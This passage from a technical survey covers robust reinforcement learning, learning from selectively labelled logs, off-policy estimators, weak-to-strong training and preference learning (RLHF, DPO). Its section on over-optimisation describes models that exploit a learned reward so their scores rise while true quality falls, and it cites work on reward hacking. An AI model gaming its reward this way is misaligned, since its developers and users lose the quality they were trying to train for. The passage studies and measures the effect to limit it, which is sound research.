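The result is reversed when the chi-squared divergence defines the uncertainty set. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that robust learning never needs fewer samples than standard learning in this case, and that it needs more by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ once $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. Because $\sigma$ measures something different in each set, the same value does not imply the same protection.

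Their explanation is that a total variation set has nearly the same shape everywhere, so a small error in the estimated probabilities causes a similarly small error in the worst-case return. Worst-case returns also vary less between states than ordinary returns do, which makes them easier to estimate. The shape of a chi-squared set depends on the probabilities at its centre, so a small error in those probabilities can cause a much larger error in the worst-case return.

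Even with total variation distance, robustness can require more data. Yang, Chen and Chi allow some state–action pairs to be less uncertain than others, as in the robot example, and find that the number of samples is proportional to

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is larger than about } \sigma H_0,\\ \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if it is smaller,}\end{cases}$$

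where $H_\sigma$ is the equivalent of $H_0$ for the robust problem. If the builder needs only a rough answer, ordinary training is accurate enough and robustness adds nothing to the sample requirement. For a precise answer, the robot's $H_\sigma$ is 3.6, so the extra term is 1.3 and the data requirement rises by about a third. If the robot took 100 steps to get up, the requirement would be ten times as large.

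### The RobustRLlib benchmark

These theorems cover small problems with a known list of states. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested robust reinforcement learning on simulated robots, vehicles and mazes. Their October 2026 library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, and they evaluated policies under 273 altered conditions.

The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 of these conditions. By default, each algorithm trains on the unaltered task, and the researchers change the environment only when they test the finished policy. The changes have four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The researchers rescale scores so that 100 matches a strong reference policy and 0 usually matches random actions.

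Robust algorithms scored higher than standard ones at every level of alteration, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the alterations grew, and the robust algorithms' advantage was smallest under the most severe alterations, when it was most needed. Domain randomisation, a popular method, varies the simulator's physics during training. For the walking robots, it covered changes of up to 10%, the same as the mildest test level, so part of its success at that level came from conditions already seen in training.

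Much of the lead comes from the algorithms on which the robust methods are built. Chen and colleagues calculated the gain in two ways:

| How the method adds robustness | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of the six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, by changing what the learner optimises | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, by altering the training environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
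| Offline, by changing what the learner optimises | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, by altering the training data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, by training on a model's simulated futures | +2.5 | +9.8 |

Online methods interact with a simulator, and offline methods learn from a fixed log of past actions. The left-hand column is the fairer test of robust training, just as comparing matched architectures was for image classifiers, but it covers only the 10 methods with a matching base algorithm. The uncertainty intervals for the last two gains in that column include zero. The online figures may be somewhat too favorable to robust training, because two of the methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm.

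The benchmark provides much less evidence about how much performance robust methods lose in ordinary conditions. Chen and colleagues also tested every policy in the unchanged environment, but they present those scores in charts and don't report the average loss. The 10.3-point lead under mild changes suggests that robust methods lose little performance near ordinary conditions, at least compared with the average standard algorithm. Comparing each method with its own base algorithm in the unchanged simulator, after equal training, would measure the loss directly.

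The methods did not always do best against the changes they were designed for. In tests on a hopping robot, a method trained against altered observations was also the best online method under altered actions, and domain randomisation did best when commands arrived late. Combined changes were much harder. When physics, sensing and timing changed together, the strongest online and offline methods both scored less than half of what they had in the unchanged environment. Delays alone cut the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a late command makes it fall.

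A method can also score well on a task while breaking safety limits. In a test with a robot arm opening a drawer under altered physics, domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that adds a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes. SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted limit in 84% of runs, while domain randomisation did so in none.

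## Learning from partial feedback and unreliable labels

Banks, courts and shops often have only a log of what they did and what happened next. Someone who builds a new system from such a log can misjudge how good it is and how much ordinary performance it loses by being cautious.

### Selective labels in bail and lending

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them first. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk-assessment tools, so these missing outcomes affect many decisions.

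In the large sample of bail cases in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those failed to appear in court. Judges set bail for the other 31%. Of these, 45% eventually got out and 9% failed to appear, or one in five of those who got out. The defendants who did not get out made up about 17% of the total. Overall, 13% of defendants failed to appear. If we ignore any effect of bail on the defendants who got out, releasing everyone would have led to a rate between 13% (if all the jailed defendants had appeared) and 30% (if none had).

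*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants estimates a person's risk given that a judge already thought release was safe. The court needs an estimate for every defendant, and even an experiment may not provide one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses an experiment in Wisconsin that compared judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendations. When a judge required cash bail, the experiment could not show what would have happened if the defendant had been released on a signature. It also included no cases that the algorithm decided alone.

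Whether a lender can correct for rejected applicants' missing outcomes depends on why it rejected them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, distinguish two cases. If the lender used only the facts in its records, a model such as logistic regression needs no correction in principle. If staff also used unrecorded information, like the loan officers' impressions of applicants in the first section, reweighting the records can't correct the error.

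Retraining can make the error worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and one in ten of another. The bank's first model slightly favours the rarer type, so only those applicants get loans, and all of them repay. A single parameter sets both types' scores, and retraining on the approved loans pushes it to its limit, which raises the rare type's score and lowers the common type's. The bank becomes more certain that it should refuse 90% of its applicants. A model trained on all the labels would have treated the two types alike.

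Tests on approved cases mislead too. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that such tests overstate a model's accuracy because they contain only the applicants who looked least risky. The tests can also hide unfairness completely, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves. Suppose a bank approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 40% in another. Measured on approved applicants alone, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, so the disparity disappears.

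The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants at random from those who would otherwise be rejected. Take the bank from the first section, which earns €100 on a full loan if it is repaid and loses €500 if it isn't, and suppose 60% of the people it rejects would repay. Each random approval loses €140 on average, so with 500 of them the bank would lose about €70,000 and learn the repayment rate to within about 4 percentage points. With the smaller secured loan, the same test costs €12,000, though people may repay secured loans at a different rate.

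Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of randomly approved loans to check cheaper methods. One method uses prior knowledge of rejected applicants' default rate to draw plausible outcomes for them, computes the model's performance on all applicants, and repeats this many times. They estimate that a lender who used this method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profit by about 8%. Inferring labels for rejected applicants and training on them had only modest potential.

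### Inverse propensity weighting

If the old system made its choices partly by chance, a builder can estimate how a new policy would have done without running it. Suppose a shop has logged 1,000 decisions about which of two offers to show a customer. It showed offer A 900 times, with 45% success, and offer B 100 times, with 50% success. B looks better, but the shop mostly showed it to regular customers, who buy more anyway:

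| Customers | Offer A | Offer B | Chance of being shown B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 regular | 273 of 420 bought (65%) | 48 of 80 bought (60%) | 16% |
| 500 new | 132 of 480 bought (27.5%) | 2 of 20 bought (10%) | 4% |
| All 1,000 | 405 of 900 bought (45%) | 50 of 100 bought (50%) | |

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) corrects for this by counting each result more heavily the less likely the old system was to produce it:

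$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

Here $x_i$ describes the customer, $a_i$ is the offer shown and $r_i$ the result. The old system showed that offer with probability $\mu$, and the new policy would show it with probability $\pi$. For a policy that always shows B, each success with a regular customer counts 1/0.16 = 6.25 times and each success with a new customer counts 25 times. The estimate is (48 × 6.25 + 2 × 25)/1,000 = 35%. The same calculation gives 46.25% for always showing A, so A is the better offer.

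IPW needs three things from the log:

- the probability with which the old system took each action, or enough information to estimate it
- every fact that influenced both the choice and the result
- some chance, for every kind of case, of each action the new policy would take

The last requirement, called overlap, can hold for a combined log even if it fails for part of the log. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) divides by the average probability across all the systems that contributed data. The shop's 4% could be the average of one system that never showed B to new customers and another that showed it to 8% of them. In large samples, dividing by the average never gives a noisier estimate than dividing by the probability from each record's own system.

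The weakness of IPW is that its estimates are noisy. The estimate of how B does with new customers is based on only two purchases, and one more would have raised the overall figure by 2.5 points.

### Doubly robust estimation

A builder could instead train a model $\hat q(x,a)$ to predict the result of each action and average its predictions, which researchers call the direct method. The estimate is steadier but inherits any error in the model. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

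$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the shop's model crudely predicts that B succeeds with half of all customers. The 80 regular customers who saw B bought 48 times, 8 more than predicted, and the 20 new customers who saw it bought twice, 8 fewer than predicted. The correction is (8 × 6.25 − 8 × 25)/1,000 = −15 points, which lowers the estimate from the model's 50% to 35%, so the bad model does not spoil the result.

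Now suppose the model correctly predicts 60% and 10%, but the shop wrongly believes that it showed B to one customer in ten of each kind. IPW would give 50%, while the doubly robust estimate stays at 35% because the model leaves no errors to reweight. The doubly robust estimator needs the same records as IPW, but it stays accurate if either the probabilities or the model is wrong, as long as the other is right.

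It is also usually more precise. By Biswas and Zhu's variance formula, its standard error here is about 4.4 points with a good model, compared with 5.5 for IPW.

Both estimators break down when the old system followed a fixed rule. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off gives the people below it no chance of a loan, so their weight would be one divided by zero. Experienced staff can create the same problem if they consistently reject certain kinds of applicant. When the bank used a cut-off in a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, the doubly robust method's loss grew uncontrollably.

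Their own method works out a range of repayment probabilities for each rejected applicant, whose repayment the bank can't observe. The range covers the values consistent with similar approved applicants, and the method trains against a smooth approximation of the worst one. Over 400 rounds of retraining, the average range narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the resulting model came close to one trained with every label.

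The method depends on a figure for how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants, which a bank can't estimate from approved loans alone. Setting this figure 50% too high or too low left the average loss unchanged at 0.336. The bank would still need a small random sample to estimate the figure.

### Pessimism and what it gives up

Suppose now that the shop had shown B to a random tenth of all customers, so that the averages of 45% and 50% are fair estimates. A shop that trusts them shows everyone B. A pessimistic shop compares lower confidence bounds instead:

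$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\ \Big(\hat p_a - 1.96\sqrt{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)/n_a}\Big),$$

where $\hat p_a$ is the success rate of action $a$ and $n_a$ the number of times the shop tried it.

| Offer | Times shown | Success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45% | 41.7% |
| B | 100 | 50% | 40.2% |

The pessimistic rule picks A. If B's average is right, the shop's success rate will be 5 points lower than with B. A rough calculation gives about a five-in-six chance that B is better, so with two options and a lost sale as the worst outcome, pessimism is a poor choice here.

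Its value grows with the number of options. If 20 offers all had a true success rate of 45% and the shop tried each 100 times, the highest observed success rate would be about 54% on average. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) point out in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this optimiser's curse persists even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased, and that only an estimator that errs on the low side can reduce it.

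Pessimism also limits how much the shop can lose if every confidence interval contains the true value. The chosen action is then at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The shop therefore loses at most the width of the best action's interval, which is 19.6 points if B is best and 6.5 if A is best. So a pessimistic learner needs a log that covers the best action well, but not necessarily the others.

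The shop could also collect more data. If B kept succeeding half the time, about 42 more trials would lift its lower bound above A's. But a shop that adopts the pessimistic rule stops showing B and never gets those trials. The rule creates its own selective-labels problem, and the shop will never learn from its log that it is losing 5 points.

### Robust learning from logs

Pessimism protects against having too few records, but customers may also change after the log ends. Distributionally robust learning from logs applies the DRO objective to logged decisions. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance and compute the worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ as

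$$R_\delta(\pi) = \sup_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{-\alpha\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\},$$

where $r$ is the revenue from a customer under $\pi$ and $\delta$ the radius. The search over all possible populations becomes a search for one number, $\alpha$. The worst population gives each customer a weight proportional to $e^{-r/\alpha}$, so customers who bring in more revenue count for less.

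In an invented example, a hotel room sells to 50% of visitors at €100 and to 80% at €60.

| Price | Average revenue, logged population | Share who buy in the worst case ($\delta$ = 0.1) | Average revenue, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €50 | 28% | €28 |
| €60 | €48 | 60% | €36 |

The robust price is €60. It gives up €2 per visitor in ordinary conditions and earns €8 more in the worst case.

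The average in the formula must still come from a log, which records whether a visitor bought at the displayed price, but not whether they would have bought at another. Xu and colleagues combine the worst-case formula with doubly robust estimation. Few logged prices match a new price exactly, so they give weight to sales at nearby prices.

They tested the method on Expedia hotel searches, training on 500 records from hotels with one to three stars. They trained with a radius of 0.1, then ran a stress test that reweighted the data towards low revenue with a radius of 0.2. Average worst-case revenue was 6.20 for the ordinary method, 6.25 for an existing robust method based on IPW, and 6.35 for theirs. The standard errors were between 0.60 and 0.87, so the data can't establish that any of the three is better. The comparison also omits revenue under unchanged conditions, so the price of robustness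 can't be calculated from it. In their simulations, the ordinary method's worst-case results varied much more between runs than those of the robust methods. With fewer than 1,000 records, however, their doubly robust estimate of a policy's worst-case value could be less stable than the IPW version.

Robust policy learning can be less cautious when it guards against fewer kinds of change. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) allows only shifts in Y|X, the distribution of outcomes given covariates. At the same radius, this excludes every population with a different mix of covariates, so the worst-case reward can't be lower and will often be higher. The restriction suits a seller who can already observe the new customers but doesn't yet know how they will respond to prices.

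### What offline reinforcement learning pays for caution

Offline reinforcement learning applies the same ideas to sequences of decisions, using a fixed log and no further trials. The IPW weights multiply across steps. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always takes the first, only about one in 1,024 logged ten-step runs matches the new policy at every step, and each matching run gets a weight of 1,024.

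Most methods therefore learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary learner tends to overrate actions that the log rarely contains and then chooses them because they look good. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common remedy called SAC-N. It trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target for further training. Without a term that rewards varied behaviour, the target is

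$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy would take there. The minimum acts as a rough lower confidence bound, because the networks disagree most where the log has little data.

SAC-N can take a lot of computing time and memory because it often needs a large number of networks before the minimum is reliable. Taking the minimum separately for each action can also be too cautious. Suppose one network values action A at 10 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 10. The lowest estimate is 0 for both actions, but a policy that picks each half the time is worth 5 under either network's values. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minimums with a set of value estimates that covers the actions jointly, and they report better results than the ensemble methods. Li, Kuhn and Sutter aim for the least cautious estimate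 whose chance of overstating the reward shrinks at a chosen rate. This leads to a robust MDP without rectangularity, and the running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Robustness may cost the most where the log lacks data. Chenreddy and Delage discuss an operator who must decide when to replace a worn machine. A nervous operator replaces it early, so the log has little or no data on how older machines perform. In a hypothetical example, a machine costs €1,000 and the operator replaces it after four months, though it could safely have run for eight. A pessimistic learner will copy the early replacement, at €250 a month instead of €125, and ten more years of the same operator's records would not change its choice.

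### Combining weak labels

A log at least contains the true results of the actions taken, but for some tasks the builder has only weak labels from rules of thumb, hurried annotators or other models, and has to combine several of these sources.

With three sources that are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Equal votes work badly when the sources differ in quality. If one source is right 90% of the time and two are right 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, worse than the best source alone. The best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the source's odds of being right. The weights here are 2.20 for the strong source and 0.41 for each weak one, so the two weak sources cannot outvote the strong one.

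The builder can estimate these accuracies without any correct labels by checking how often the sources agree. Suppose there are two equally common answers and the errors are independent. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy of source $i$, and $c_{ij}$ the share of cases where sources $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share where they disagree. Then $c_{ij} = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$, so

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

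In the example, the strong source agrees with each weak one 58% of the time, and the weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, which means the strong source is 90% accurate.

The method fails badly if the errors are not independent. If the third source copies the second, they always agree, and the same calculation rates both at 100% and the strong source at 58%.

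Weak labels can also become unreliable when conditions change. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied experiments that use a gene-editing tool to suppress genes. Lacking a direct measure of success, they derived a score from changes in gene activity between day 2 and day 7. They then measured how well a linear model's ranking matched the score's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The match was 0.442 under the training conditions, 0.399 when the model was trained on a different cell line, and 0.008 when it was trained on day-2 measurements and tested on day-7 ones. More flexible models did little better on the day-7 test, at 0.056 and 0.139.

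Part of this collapse may come from how the score is calculated, since a higher day-2 level lowers it and a higher day-7 level raises it. Shoeibi and colleagues report the same pattern with labels they recomputed externally. They suggest unstable feature importance as a warning sign that is easy to check. The most important features stayed fairly stable between cell lines but changed sharply over time.

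### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supplies the labels for a stronger one. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model has learned a great deal from pretraining, so it may pick up the task from the weak labels without copying all their mistakes.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

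$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}},$$

with accuracy on the same test cases in every position. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 70% after training on its labels and 85% after training on correct ones, the PGR is 10/25 = 40%. At zero the strong model is no better than its teacher, and below zero it is worse.

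In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (October 2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues trained weak image classifiers under one set of conditions and used them to label images from another. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model trained on those labels did worse than its weak teacher.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one. The strong model first trains only on images that all the weak models label alike, with the weights held equal. Training then alternates between adjusting the strong model and adjusting the weights. Without the first stage, RAVEN could easily reduce its loss by favoring whichever weak model happened to agree with the strong model's early predictions. The most accurate weak model usually ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN is never given the weak models' true accuracy.

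The table gives accuracy in per cent, with three weak models for RAVEN:

| Images | Weak model | Strong model, plain weak labels | Strong model, RAVEN | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90 | 66.83 | 67.90 | 74.49 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.83 | 46.82 | 52.79 | 94.76 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 66.90 | 67.83 | 73.67 | 97.93 |
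| Satellite images from another period | 26.18 | 25.68 | 29.46 | 59.72 |

Plain weak-to-strong training recovered about 61% of the gap on ImageNet but an average of 1.8% on the three shifted datasets. RAVEN raised that average to 16.1%, or 19.3% with five to seven weak models. Most of the drop from ImageNet therefore remained, although some of it may come from the datasets themselves. Under ordinary conditions, RAVEN was about one percentage point more accurate than plain training, but it requires training several weak models.

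Jeon and colleagues' main claim, an improvement of over 30%, is relative to the best rival method. On images, PGR rose 55%, from 10.4% to 16.1%, which is a gain of less than 2 points of accuracy. PGR can also make a small gain look large. On shifted product reviews, RAVEN recovered 75% of the gap for one pair of language models, but the gap was 4 points. On medical exam questions with a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised PGR from 17.5% to 19.0%.

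In the main tests, the weak models differed only in their random seeds, so they poorly imitated human annotators with different backgrounds. When Jeon and colleagues trained each weak model on a different source of images, plain training fell to −2.1% and RAVEN reached 10.5%.

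## Learning from human preferences

When a decision has no correct answer to record, such as how to word a refusal letter, builders can train on people's comparisons between options instead. Comparisons also help when people could score the options but would do it badly. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, point out that scores on an absolute scale are noisy, vary from person to person and are expensive to collect, while choosing between two options is easier and more consistent. However, comparisons measure only relative quality, so both answers may be poor even if people prefer A to B nine times out of ten.

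### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on example answers. This model is the reference policy.
2. Draw two responses from it for each of many prompts, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model to the comparisons.
4. Train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

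Step 3 needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Most builders use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means that people choose each response half the time, and a gap of 3 means that they choose the better one 95% of the time. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other, it minimises the average of

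$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Recording errors predictably shrink the inferred reward gap. Suppose the true gap is 1, so people prefer the better response 73.1% of the time, but 10% of the comparisons are recorded backwards. The better response then wins 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that fits these data perfectly infers a gap of ln(0.685/0.315), or about 0.78.

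| True gap | True preference for the better response | Recorded preference with 10% errors | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |

If 10% of preference labels are flipped at random, even the worst response wins at least 10% of its recorded comparisons, so the fitted reward gap between two responses cannot exceed ln 9, about 2.2. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but it understates how bad the worst ones are, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. A builder who knows the error rate can correct for it in the training loss. Systematic errors do more damage. If annotators tend to favour long answers, the reward model can rank a long, poor answer above a short, good one, and correcting for random errors will not prevent this.

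### Optimising a policy, with or without the reward model

Step 4 trains the policy $\pi$ on the fitted reward $\hat r$:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given move. Practitioners usually solve this problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

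In theory, the exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. For example, if the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the better response 88% of the time. With the fitted gap of 0.78, the policy gives it only 83% of the time. Random recording errors therefore keep the policy closer to the reference policy than the builder intended.

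Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to avoid training a reward model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, set out the derivation. Taking logarithms of the exact solution and rearranging gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels from the reward gap. Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the recorded pairs:

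$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The builder can minimise this loss with ordinary supervised training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as more stable and easier to train than PPO, but sensitive to noisy data and prone to overfitting. Sahu and Wells add that the policy still contains an implicit reward, which may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

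### Over-optimisation

Training searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. Some responses unlike any that people compared score highly only because the model overrates them. As training goes on, the scores keep rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a form of the optimiser's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people, which let them compute the true quality of any response. They studied best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, as well as reinforcement learning. For best-of-$n$, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the shape of their curve as

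$$R_{\text{true}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K,$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy and the constants depend on the reward model. With invented constants $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 0.5$, the gain in true reward is:

| KL divergence from the reference policy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0 |

On any curve of this shape, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks. Stopping at half the peak divergence loses 9% of the maximum gain, and going to twice the peak divergence loses 17%, so a builder who is unsure where the peak is should stop early.

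DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites experiments in which DPO over-optimised before finishing one pass through the data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern in RLHF, DPO and systems that choose among several responses at the time of use.

The newest measurements, from September 2026, show how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these judgements and optimised against them. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to

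$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held across model sizes, with noisy preferences and for two ways of optimising.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. The best of $N$ such draws exceeds the average by about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$, which caps the gain that the data can support. If only a share $p$ of all responses would suit a given prompt, the number of useful responses falls to about $2pM$. A separate argument caps the gain at $s\sqrt{2K}$ however much data there is. Together,

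$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The builder should therefore let the policy move by about $\log(pM)$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, this budget is 5.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 8.0 and increase the achievable gain by about 18%. By the square-root rule, a builder who allows half the budget that the data support loses 29% of the gain.

$p$ is hard to measure, so the result is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to its absolute size. A gold model also lacks the biases that human annotators share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system on fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high score from the reward model is not enough.

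### Reward models trained for the worst mix of prompts

A limit on KL divergence does not protect against a change in what users ask. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) applied distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to each stage of preference learning. The size of their uncertainty set, $\rho$, is the share of probability that may move from some comparisons to others.

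For each small batch of comparisons, the program computes the loss on every pair and moves a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten, each pair starts with a weight of 0.1, so with $\rho = 0.2$ the two easiest pairs drop to zero and the hardest rises to 0.3. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the program trains almost entirely on the hardest pair in each batch, which may be hard because an annotator made a mistake.

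Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark with a different mix of prompts. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the better response a higher score, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Size of the uncertainty set | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
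| None (standard training) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best size was 0.2, but its lead of 0.6 points over standard training is within the margin of error. The gain of 4.6 points on reasoning is more promising, though results varied by almost 2 points between runs. The clearest difference is a loss of 2.5 points on hard chat prompts. Above 0.2 the model became much worse and much less predictable, so the harm from setting the size too high is far larger than the possible gain from setting it well.

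Robust DPO tolerated larger sets. On test cases from the same source as the training data, the score rose from 60.9 with standard DPO to 64.5 with the largest set. Robustness did not reduce ordinary performance, perhaps because the reweighting also limited overfitting. On two other benchmarks, robust DPO's score peaked at set sizes of 0.8 and 0.4 and then declined. Robust PPO, trained on only 5,000 examples, mostly scored within about a point of standard PPO.

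Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* why distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can become too pessimistic with preference data. When KL divergence defines the uncertainty set, the worst case multiplies each example's weight by an exponential function of its loss, so a few mislabelled pairs can dominate training. Their method, DoRA, trains a classifier to recognise responses like the ones people preferred, then reduces the weight of examples that don't resemble them, so a high loss on a doubtful example has less effect.

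In their test on a public set of conversations, with a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO won 74.8% of comparisons, DoRA 75.4%, and a rival method that corrects for flipped labels 77.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 72.9%, DoRA 75.4%, and the rival method 74.2%. Most of these differences are about as large as the reported variation of 1 to 2 points. None of the robust methods did worse than DPO on these unaltered data.

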